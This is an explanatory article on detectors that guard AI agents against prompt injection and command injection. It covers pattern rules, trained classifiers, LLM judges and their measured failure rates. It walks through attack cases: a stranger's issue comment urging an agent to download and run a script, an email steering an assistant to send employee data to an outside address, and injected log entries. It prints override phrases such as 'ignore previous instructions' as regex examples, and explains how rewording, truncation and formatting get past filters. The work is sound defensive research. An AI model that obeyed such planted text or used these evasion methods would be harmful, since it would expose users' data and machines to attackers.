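# Social-engineering and command-injection detectors for AI agents: what they catch and where they fail

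## What an agent reads and runs, and what a detector looks for

An AI agent is a language model together with tools, which are programs that act on its output by opening files, fetching web pages, sending email or running commands in a shell (a text interface for controlling an operating system). People use agents to repair code, sort mail and book travel. Strangers write much of the text an agent reads during these tasks, and some write it to make the agent act against its user. A detector is any component that examines the agent's traffic (the requests, tool calls and tool outputs that pass between agent, user and tools) or the effects of that traffic, and flags what looks like an attack.

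### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The software around the model, often called the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a shell command. The harness carries out the call, appends the resulting text (the tool output) to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies to the user without requesting another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

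Each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, until the conversation grows so long that the harness compresses it. A sentence planted in a file that the agent opens at step 3 is therefore still in the prompt at step 30. In Bolin's example, the model asks for the contents of a README, the file that introduces a software project, and the returned text begins with an installation command. The command is harmless, but it shows how commands written by other people enter the prompt during ordinary work, without a break-in or a mistake by the user.

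### Attacks that arrive as text

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in content that the agent reads, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types the hostile instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of the indirect form and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. Their attacker needs access only to data that the application is likely to retrieve, not to the application itself.

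*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task G<sub>u</sub>, an agent, and an external source whose content X<sub>e</sub> the agent consults. An attacker controls part of that content, M<sub>a</sub> ⊂ X<sub>e</sub>. The agent often has to read X<sub>e</sub> to complete G<sub>u</sub>, and M<sub>a</sub> can change what the agent does even though whoever wrote it has no authority over the agent. On this definition, whether text is an injection depends on who wrote it and whether they had authority to instruct the agent. Much of the difficulty of detection arises because neither fact may be apparent from the wording.

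Some prompt injections openly tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Social engineering of an agent is indirect prompt injection that works through a plausible story, such as a claimed permission, an urgent deadline or a supposed company rule. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, however, applies the term "social engineering" to prompt injection in general.

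Command injection means getting a shell to run a command that its legitimate user did not intend. An attacker can do this by persuasion, planting text that leads the agent to issue the command itself. That command may be well formed. The older method is to put a command in data that a program passes to the shell. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that looks up internet addresses by joining the word "nslookup" to whatever host name a visitor supplies and passing the result to the shell. Shells treat certain characters, including the semicolon, as separators between commands, so if a visitor supplies a host name, a semicolon and a second command, the shell runs both commands.

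MITRE also lists a variant in which the program takes the entire command from its input, which the programmer never meant an untrusted party to reach. An agent with a shell tool is designed to run whole commands written by the model, so anyone who can steer the model can choose the command.

Agents are also still vulnerable through the data route. A March 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listings concerns Ridvay Code, a coding agent with a module that automatically approved supposedly safe commands. The module relied on text patterns that didn't account for a shell feature that allows one command to be placed inside another's argument. It could therefore approve a command that looked harmless and let the hidden one run without asking the user.

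### Why only one of these has a structural remedy

Software developers have long known how to close the data route. The July 2024 *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the US cyber security agency, and the FBI calls this class of flaw preventable and tells manufacturers to keep user input separate from the command. A Python program should create a folder with the language's built-in function. If it must start an outside program, it should pass the program's name and arguments as separate items in a list. No shell then parses the text, so a semicolon in a folder name is just an ordinary character.

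Passing arguments as data still leaves room for argument injection, which MITRE warns about. In this kind of attack, the receiving program misinterprets a value, for instance by treating a name that begins with a dash as an option. These faults are narrow, and a developer can find and test for them. But passing arguments as data does not protect against persuasion. If an attacker persuades the model to run a program that downloads and runs a stranger's script, even a carefully written tool will pass that request to the operating system unchanged.

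In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why prompt injection can't be fixed inside the model the way SQL injection can be fixed in database queries. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection slips commands into a query through a form field. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the user's values separately, so the database engine can never interpret a value as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the small unit of text that a model predicts. Codex does attach roles to the messages in its prompt, but clever text can overcome them because a role, by Bolin's account, indicates how much weight the content should have.

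David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Designers can fix the classical kind, but for language models David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, above all with fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do, and giving up the application if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C considers detection a useful mitigation, but warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

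This argument is based on how current models work, and David C says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. It does not rule out a future model that separates instructions from data, and it does not apply to limits enforced outside the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports a similar position from OpenAI, which calls deterministic security guarantees "challenging" and expects the work to take years. A detector's value therefore depends on how many attacks it catches and how much legitimate work it interrupts.

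### One hostile instruction and one honest one

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug from a project's public issue list and run the tests. The agent opens the README, where the maintainers ask contributors to install the project's dependencies (the outside packages it relies on) with the usual package manager. It then opens the issue. Below the bug report, a stranger has commented that the tests will fail without a "required setup step", which is to download a script from a given address and run it. Only the comment is hostile, but both texts contain setup instructions, and both reach the model as tool output that the user didn't write.

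The UT Austin teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* use a similar case, in which a note in a proposed code change presents uploading a secret key as a requirement of the testing system.

A detector that flags every instruction will also flag legitimate ones, such as those in a README. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlignSentinel* that existing detectors commonly make this error, and they sort inputs into three classes. A misaligned instruction attempts to override the intended task, an aligned instruction is consistent with it, and a non-instruction input does neither. Their example of an aligned instruction is "use active voice for clarity", which a grammar checker returns to a writing assistant. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found the same weakness in its own defence, where most false alarms came from legitimate text that resembles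 instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

The three classes fit the README easily but fit the stranger's comment less well, because the comment claims to serve the user's task rather than replace it. Whether its instruction is aligned depends on whether the step is required and what the script contains, and neither can be determined from the comment alone.

A file's name also doesn't show whether its contents are honest. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted hostile instructions in README files and got a commercial computer-use agent to send out private data in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in their user study noticed the planted text. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave coding agents projects whose setup documents pointed to wrong packages or wrong sources. The agents corrected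 obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but they almost always installed from untrusted sources. They raised no false warnings on honest control projects, though Bagmar and Saraf describe that set of projects as narrow. The README in the running example is honest by assumption, but a detector can't assume that about the files it checks.

### Four places for a detector

An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to put text before the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that does damage in the wrong context. OpenAI borrows these terms from older security engineering. A detector can intervene at four points between the attacker's text and the damage.

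**Incoming text.** The detector examines each tool output before the harness adds it to the prompt. It may be a trained classifier (a small model fine-tuned to score text as a possible injection) or an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to decide whether the text is manipulative). *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a deployment in which the system either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a person. A detector at this point can act before the comment influences the model. However, it usually doesn't have access to the user's request. Of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, only one could accept the request as an input, and its documentation did not cover that use.

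**Command text.** The detector examines only the proposed shell command before it runs, so how persuasive the comment is no longer matters. But the README's command and the stranger's command both download code from the internet and run it, as do the install commands of many honest projects.

An action reviewer is a model that decides whether a proposed tool call is safe and authorised by the user. It compares the call with the user's original request, which here was to fix a bug and run the tests. That request covers installing the listed dependencies, but probably not running a script from an address in a stranger's comment. The user never ruled that out, so the reviewer has to judge how much a short request permits.

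A monitor in the operating system can record which files a running program opens, which other programs it starts and which machines it contacts. In one test task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user asks the agent to follow a project's README, which calls for a setup script. The script installs the genuine dependencies, but also a hidden recurring job that gives an outsider access to the machine. The command looks like it runs an ordinary script, and the user did ask for the README's steps. Unless someone reads the script, the hidden job can be detected only once the script runs. By then some harm may be irreversible. UT Austin's slides point out that a backup can restore files but can't undo the leak of a secret.

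### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Many detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of attacks it misses.

Liu measured these rates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The set contained 585 benign tool outputs and 432 with planted instructions. The table shows the results for PIGuard, an openly available classifier from 2025. The counts are calculated from Liu's percentages.

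| PIGuard's threshold | Benign outputs flagged (of 585) | FPR | Injected outputs flagged (of 432) | Detection rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 0.5 | 117 | 20.0% | 316 | 73.1% | 116 |
| Raised to hold FPR at 1% | 6 or fewer | about 1% | 9 | 2.1% | 423 |

At its default setting, PIGuard catches nearly three in four attacks and flags one in five benign outputs. If an operator raises the threshold until false alarms are rare, it catches almost no attacks. A detection rate is therefore not very informative without its false-positive rate (FPR), because an operator can raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms.

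The lower row is based on few cases. The 585 benign outputs appear to be 195 distinct ones, each counted three times, once per attack template, so one or two high-scoring outputs determine the threshold. Still, Liu's 95% interval for the detection rate is 0.0% to 4.4%, so detection collapses even at the upper end.

The remaining two measures concern the whole agent. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that take effect with the defence running. It can differ widely from the share that the detector misses, since the model may ignore an injection the detector missed, and a user may approve an action despite a warning. The rate also depends on the harness. Bagmar and Saraf ran one model in two harnesses against the same attack, a setup document that pointed to an untrusted package source. The agent caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs in one harness but in only 9 of 30 in the other,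 where the attack success rate was therefore 70%. Neither test used a dedicated detector.

The task success rate is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with the defence running. False alarms lower it, and the chance of at least one grows with each output the agent reads. A single flag can be enough to stop the task. In Liu's replay of 97 tasks with no attack present, PIGuard at its default threshold flagged at least one output in 58. If every flag stops the task, the agent can complete at most 39 of the 97 tasks, or 40%.

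All the attacks in Liu's test came from fixed, published templates. An adaptive attacker rewords the comment until it gets past the detector, so Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds. This limit does not apply to the false-positive rates, which don't depend on the attacker.

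## Rules and trained classifiers that scan incoming text

A scanner of incoming text can usually judge a tool output only by its wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reviewed open-source scanners and found that the widely used ones combine hand-written patterns, trained classifiers and lookups against a store of past attacks. Patterns and classifiers do most of the detection, and they make different mistakes.

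### From raw text to a verdict

Scanning starts with normalisation, which undoes disguised spellings. An attacker can write "3xpl0it" for "exploit", replace a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one, or insert zero-width characters, and a pattern for the plain word will no longer match. Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a step that reverses all three. However, that step belongs to a component that monitors conversations between agents, and the tutorial does not list it for the toolkit's injection detector. Operators should therefore test the detector with altered spellings before relying on it. The scanner should also normalise only a copy of the text, because changing characters in the original can break a file name or a command.

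A classifier can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so the scanner splits a long tool output into segments. For Meta's Prompt Guard models, Liu used segments of 512 tokens, scored each one, and took the highest score as the score of the whole output. Averaging the scores would let an attacker dilute the score of one hostile sentence with pages of harmless text.

Taking the maximum means that each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. A document of 10,000 tokens fills 20 such segments. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole document would be 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. The real figure is probably lower because segments of one document resemble each other, but long outputs still carry more risk than short ones.

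Many classifiers come without a step that splits long text into windows and scans each one. Liu ran each detector as its published documentation directs, which for most of them meant cutting off any text beyond the input limit. Unless the operator adds windowing, an attacker can evade such a classifier by placing malicious text past that limit.

Finally, the scanner compares the score with the threshold. Rules follow the same sequence, with a match supplying the score. They have no token limit, so they can search the whole text.

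### Pattern rules

Microsoft's detector uses regular expressions, which describe patterns of text. The expression `ignore\s+(all\s+)?previous\s+instructions` matches "ignore previous instructions", with or without "all" and with any amount of space between the words. Each pattern belongs to one of seven attack types, and each type has its own threat level and confidence. The confidence is set for the type and not estimated for the particular text, although it looks like a probability.

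Operators choose among three settings. "Strict" requires a confidence of at least 0.3, "balanced" (the default) at least 0.5, and "permissive" at least 0.7. Permissive also requires a threat level of high or above, while the other two require only low or above. These values determine the last column of the table.

| Attack type | What the text contains | Confidence | Threat level | Settings that flag it |
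|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | An order to forget or ignore earlier instructions | 0.9 | High | All three |
| Delimiter attack | Formatting that imitates the start of a system message | 0.7 | Medium | Strict, balanced |
| Role play | A request to act as a model without restrictions | 0.85 | High | All three |
| Context manipulation | A claim that the agent's real instructions are different | 0.8 | Medium | Strict, balanced |
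| Encoding attack | Encoded text, or a request to decode and follow it | 0.8–0.85 | High | All three |
| Canary leak | A secret marker that the operator planted in the agent's instructions | 0.95 | Critical | All three |
| Multi-turn escalation | A claim that the model has already agreed | 0.75 | Medium | Strict, balanced |

With these values, moving from balanced to strict changes nothing for the built-in types, because none has a confidence below 0.7. The lower thresholds matter only for other patterns with lower scores. Moving to permissive switches off three types entirely because of their threat level. Two of them cover false claims of authority and of earlier consent, the types closest to social engineering.

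Operators can add their own patterns, a list of phrases to block, and a list of phrases never to flag. If the detector has an internal error, it reports a critical threat, so the error blocks text instead of letting it through.

Suppose the honest README in the running example ends its setup instructions with "You are now ready to run the tests." Microsoft intends the direct-override pattern `you\s+are\s+now` to catch sentences such as "You are now an unrestricted assistant", but it also matches the README with a confidence of 0.9, so all three settings flag the file. The stranger's comment about a "required setup step" contains no override, assumed role or encoded text. None of the patterns printed in the tutorial matches it, so even the strict setting would let it through. The operator could add a pattern for instructions to download and run something, but that would also flag many honest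 READMEs.

Other harmless strings in coding work cause the same problem. One pattern for detecting base64, an encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols, matches any run of 20 or more such characters. It also matches a commit identifier, the 40-character label that the version-control program Git gives each change. Unless the detector applies a further check, it would flag a list of recent commits as an encoding attack.

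Rules work well on phrasings their writers anticipated, and they add almost no delay because they don't run a neural network. Munirathinam, who created the open-source detector prompt-shield, tested its patterns on 8,276 attacks from three published collections, with the tool's classifier and newer components switched off. The patterns caught about 92% of explicit overrides, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections that, like the stranger's comment, lacked override keywords.

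### What rewording does to rules

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) placed a filter of eight regular expressions in front of a simulated chat model to catch well-known phrases such as "ignore previous" and "repeat above". With the filter in place, no attack succeeded from a fixed set of six jailbreak prompts (attempts to get a model to drop its restrictions) and two prompts designed to extract the model's hidden instructions.

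Maiorano then assembled 60 broader attack templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words.

| Attack type | Original templates blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Extracting hidden instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| All five types tested | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

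The upper rows are the fairer test because the bottom row includes 32 templates of kinds that the filter had no patterns for. In the upper rows, most of the drop in the blocking rate came before any paraphrasing. The filter blocked all eight fixed prompts but only about a fifth of a wider selection, and rewording removed most of the blocking that remained.

The counts are small, and the 95% interval for the 20% figure runs from 8% to 42%. One model wrote all the paraphrases, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 to confirm that they kept the attack's intent. The attacks were direct requests to a chat model, not text planted in tool outputs. A larger set of patterns would presumably start from a higher rate, but it would still have the weakness that David C warns of in phrase filters, because a regular expression matches only strings.

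Developers can make matching more tolerant of rewording. Munirathinam adapted sequence alignment, which bioinformatics researchers use to find related stretches of genetic material despite substitutions. The detector lines up incoming text with known attacks and gives partial credit for synonyms listed in a table. On one public set of prompts, it raised the F1 score from 0.033 to 0.378 without new false alarms on the set's 56 benign prompts. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

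On a harder set of 339 benign sentences, the same addition raised false alarms from 3 to 13. When Munirathinam simulated an attacker who knew the synonym table, detection fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none.

### How developers train a classifier

A trained classifier replaces the list of phrases with examples. Developers collect texts and label each one benign or injected. They start from an encoder, a language model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. They add a final layer that converts those numbers into two scores, z<sub>0</sub> for benign and z<sub>1</sub> for injected, and turn the scores into a probability of injection:

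p = e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>0</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup>)

Fine-tuning adjusts the network to reduce cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an injected text and −log(1 − p) for a benign one. With natural logarithms, the loss for a benign text is about 0.11 at p = 0.1 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99, so confident mistakes influence training the most.

A classifier's score reflects the mix of texts it was trained on, where attacks are usually far more common than in an agent's ordinary traffic. About one in five texts in PIGuard's training data, for instance, was an injection. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a tool output has an 80% chance of being an attack.

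A classifier scores the whole passage, so it can recognise rewordings that nobody listed in advance. Munirathinam concludes that classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, but raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes how Meta built Prompt Guard 2, a widely used family of classifiers. The first Prompt Guard was meant to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore narrowed the second version to explicit techniques: orders to ignore earlier instructions, deceptive changes of role, and formatting that imitates the model's internal prompts. It is not designed to catch a plausible story that uses none of these techniques.

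The training data combined benign web text, user prompts and ordinary instructions with known attacks, synthetic attacks, and examples that testers had found by attacking earlier versions. Meta added a term to the cross-entropy loss, meant to reduce confident false alarms on benign prompts unlike those in training. The term draws on a method that computes an "energy" for each input, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs. With two classes, the energy is −log(e<sup>z<sub>0</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup>). Meta also made the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, harder to fool with inserted spaces or broken-up words.

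Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These counts exclude the large table that converts tokens into numbers, and Liu gives totals of 279 million and 71 million. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends the smaller model to developers who have limited computing power and need only English. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19.3.

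On Meta's private set of English jailbreaks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 88.7% for the smaller one and 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. When Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, the larger model reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while task success barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.0%. All the attacks in that replay used a single template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

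### Honest text with suspicious words

Over-defence is a classifier's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2, an openly available classifier, labelled the question an injection. When Li and Liu plotted how much weight the classifier gave to each word, "ignore" received far more than the rest. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the word itself as evidence of an attack.

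To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 benign sentences that contain such trigger words. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of ordinary prompts and in a collection of attacks, and calculated the difference for each word w:

Δr(w) = R<sub>b</sub>(w) − R<sub>m</sub>(w)

R<sub>b</sub> is the word's rank among ordinary prompts and R<sub>m</sub> is its rank among attacks, where rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word ranked 2,000th among ordinary prompts and 50th among attacks would score 1,950. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini used these to write 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu reviewed the sentences by hand.

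Li and Liu first released their results in October 2024, and several of the models they tested have since had successors. The first Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 336 of the 339 sentences in NotInject, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 147. Llama Guard 3, a much larger Meta model that screens for harmful content, flagged only one, but it caught just 28% of attacks in the accompanying tests. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the set is useful only alongside a measure of how many attacks a detector catches.

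Li and Liu also trained their own classifier, first released as InjecGuard and now better known as PIGuard. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base, a general-purpose encoder, on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. The data contained few attacks hidden in formats such as spreadsheet files, so Li and Liu generated 435 more examples in 17 formats. The extra examples raised the detection rate from 70.2% to 76.0% but made over-defence worse, as the share of NotInject sentences that the classifier correctly passed fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

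To correct this, Li and Liu fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one it flagged pointed to a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign sentences from random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. It then passed 87.3% of NotInject, leaving 43 false alarms, and detected 77.4% of attacks. When they instead continued training the existing classifier, it passed only 68.1% of NotInject.

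Part of this gain may have come about because the new training sentences resemble the test. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject itself, but the same model wrote both sets of sentences, following the same instructions and putting one, two or three suspicious words in each. Only the method of choosing those words differed.

Liu's 2026 tests support this doubt. In one simulated banking task, PIGuard gave the tool message "Password updated." an injection score of 1.00, although the message contains no instruction. Formatting seems to cause a large share of these false positives. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of benign README passages, but only 5.6% after Liu removed markup such as tables, badges and links. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in its detection rate.

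An operator can easily make such changes, but they don't fix the classifier. With field names removed and the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injected outputs.

### Classifiers for agent inputs

PIGuard was trained mostly on prompts and documents, but an agent's scanner usually receives records, lists and short confirmations. Three detectors from 2026 target this kind of input. The table uses Liu's configurations and gives total parameter counts.

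| Detector | Parameters | Token limit | Text beyond the limit | Known training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 279 million | 512 | Split into segments, highest score counts | Web text, prompts, known and synthetic attacks |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 71 million | 512 | Split into segments, highest score counts | As above |
| PIGuard | 184 million | 512 | Cut off | Public prompt and document datasets, generated formats |
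| Horizon-Labs | 308 million | 2,048 | Cut off | Public datasets, five of them with injections in documents and tool outputs |
| Wolf Defender | 308 million | 2,048 | Cut off | Not public |
| Sheltron | 68 million | 1,024 | Overlapping windows, highest score counts | Agent or tool-output inputs, by its developers' account |

Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data, so Liu was able to confirm that the five datasets with planted injections contained none of the attack strings used in the tests. The Horizon-Labs detector caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks in the comparison of fifteen detectors. Wolf Defender's documentation reports a test on attacks from AgentDojo, but outsiders can't check how much its training resembled that test.

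Sheltron describes its detector as a compact model for use on local machines and alongside agents. The detector gives a verdict and can also classify an attack's channel, objective and technique. It accepts labels that declare where a text came from. When Liu changed the source label from "other" to tool result, the false-positive rate on clean AgentDojo outputs fell from 28.6% to 10.6%. Sheltron tells developers that they must still enforce permissions at the point where the agent acts.

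Suppose the issue page in the running example is 1,300 tokens long, with the stranger's comment at the end. PIGuard, configured as in Liu's test, processes only the first 512 tokens, so the comment can't affect its score. Prompt Guard 2 splits the page into three segments. If these scored 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 (invented figures), the page would get the highest score, 0.30, and would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. A low score for the comment would be consistent with Prompt Guard 2's design, because the comment uses none of the explicit techniques that Meta trained the classifier to find.

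Horizon-Labs can process the whole page at once, and its training on planted instructions makes it more likely to flag the comment. The README would probably pass, since Horizon-Labs flagged only 1.1% of ordinary READMEs, emails and web pages in Liu's test. But the stranger could copy the README's wording and change only the download address. The classifier would then probably give the two nearly identical texts similar scores, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

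## Detecting manipulation that contains no obvious command

An attacker who copies the wording of an honest README gives a text scanner almost nothing to detect. In its March 2026 account of prompt injection, OpenAI argues that real attackers are moving in this direction. Early attackers could add direct orders for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. Newer models follow such orders less often, and attackers have responded by adding social engineering.

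### A persuasive email and the case against filters

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and lists a few tasks, some of them ordinary office work. Further down, the writer claims that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorised to collect an employee's details and submit them to a public address, described as a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might cover the new employee process. That figure covers one email and one unusually open-ended request, and OpenAI does not give the number of attempts.

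Many security advisers recommend an "AI firewall", a filter that sorts incoming text into attacks and ordinary input. OpenAI thinks such filters usually miss fully developed attacks like this email, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. To expose this email, a filter would need information from outside it about whether the meeting took place, whether the company has such a compliance system and whether the user authorised anything.

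OpenAI publishes no filter measurements with this argument, but other researchers have tested parts of it. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a secret token and had it summarise web pages that tried to extract the token. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 runs with openly worded attacks, but it leaked the token in 64 of 160 runs when the pages presented the leak as routine data handling, such as supplying a value that a form required. GPT-4o is an old model, and the agent took only one step per run. Similar pages failed in all 48 valid trials against the ChatGPT product, and Rahman and Kim could not determine why.

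### Cues and their honest doubles

A detector that can't check whether a story is true can still look for signs of persuasion. The table lists five signs, each with invented examples of honest business text that also contains it.

| Cue | Honest text with the same cue | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | A compliance department's notice; a maintainer's rules for contributors | Whether the writer holds that role, and whether the role covers this request |
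| Urgency | An outage alert; a reminder that an invoice is due today | Whether the deadline is real |
| Claimed prior consent | A colleague's follow-up on something the user agreed to in a meeting | The user's own record of the agreement |
| A request unrelated to the task | A booking confirmation that also asks the traveller to update a passport number | Whether the user wants the agent to do this |
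| An unusual destination | A new supplier's first invoice, with a link to its payment site | Whether the organisation has approved the address |

The information in the last column usually lies outside the text. For authority, for example, *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions: who is writing, what evidence supports the claims, and whether the user has permitted the action. A sender can prove its identity and still have no right to ask for a document to be published, so Boots does not count authority language alone as an attack.

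Some manipulative text applies no pressure. *MetaPI* (2026) describes successful attacks in which the value the attacker wanted the agent to use appeared as a platform requirement, a saved preference or a correction to an outdated record. An agent may treat an edited delivery note as a fact about the order, even though being able to edit the note doesn't give someone the right to change the customer's address.

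Damianakis and Psounis (2026) labelled thousands of published attacks in *SoK* and found that attackers usually combine techniques. A detector could therefore add up several weak cues, but honest writers combine them too. For example, a genuine outage alert may contain a claim of authority, a deadline and an order.

This overlap can cause many false alarms on contracts. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven openly available classifiers on 683 commercial contracts with no added attacks, and four classifiers flagged more than 60% of them. ProtectAI v2 gave a set of bare test instructions an average score of 0.54. Adding the standard legal opening "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" raised that average to about 1.00, as did adding "Ignore all previous instructions".

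Heimann and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers respond to what an instruction does or only to how it is worded. They built 504 sentences that put harmful instructions and a harmless one, all meant for an AI reviewer, into matching wordings. Wolf Defender flagged the harmful sentences 28 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. For every other classifier, that gap was at most 14 points. The Horizon-Labs detector flagged the harmless sentences slightly more often than the harmful ones, although it had been the best of the eleven at scoring contracts with planted attacks above the same contracts without them.

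The classifiers did even worse on three texts that asserted authority over the review without giving an explicit command. Eight of the eleven classifiers scored all three texts below the threshold, even when the texts were not embedded in a contract. Two of the other three classifiers flagged nearly every input.

### Commands disguised as advice in cloud logs

Agents that diagnose faults in cloud services read logs, the records that programs keep of their activity and errors. Error messages often include the input that caused the error, so an ordinary user of a website can put text in its logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) includes 32 attacks written for logs and similar records, along with ten harmless entries. A few attacks contained explicit override commands, while others imitated the repair advice that engineers leave for one another.

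| Detector | Attacks flagged, of 32 | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 1 | Also flagged a harmless entry |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 1 | Flagged only an open override |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0 | Missed the open overrides as well |
| AWS Bedrock's guardrail | No result | Does not inspect tool results |

AWS's guardrail can't protect against this kind of attack because the attack arrives in text that it never examines. Shah reports that the detectors flagged the same attacks once the log formatting was removed. The sample is small, and one person wrote all of it by hand. A result of 1 in 32 is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 16%.

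Two other studies found that surrounding text can hide an attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) placed mildly worded injected instructions in either a coherent document or neutral padding of the same length. At 600 characters, ProtectAI v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so length alone can't explain the low score. In Heimann and colleagues' tests, the same classifier flagged all four openly worded instructions on their own. When the instructions were inserted into contracts it had previously passed, it flagged 9% of the resulting documents, though only 11 contracts qualified for that comparison.

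### How an LLM judge reads a tool output

An LLM judge can compare a single tool output with what the user wanted. The harness sends the judge a separate prompt containing the user's request, the output marked as untrusted, and a question such as "Does this output try to steer the assistant towards something the user did not request?" The judge has no tools and does not carry out the task. It returns a verdict, sometimes with a reason, and the harness acts on the verdict.

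Operators who want a score rather than just a verdict can compare the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next token, as Biswas did with a small open model. They can also ask the judge to state its confidence, but the scores may then take only a few distinct values, which prevented Heimann and colleagues from setting their judges to a false-positive rate of exactly 1%.

The wording of the question affects what the judge finds. Heimann and colleagues asked about an instruction's target and its effect. A clause requiring a supplier to send monthly reports is directed at a party to the contract, while an instruction to leave that clause out of a summary is directed at the reviewer and changes the result. Using this test, two Claude models separated harmful from harmless instructions far better than any of the eleven classifiers.

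The smaller Claude model still flagged many harmless instructions addressed to AI reviewers. Heimann and colleagues therefore had the larger model recheck whatever the smaller one flagged, at less than a sixth of the cost of using the larger model throughout. This removes false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that the smaller model missed.

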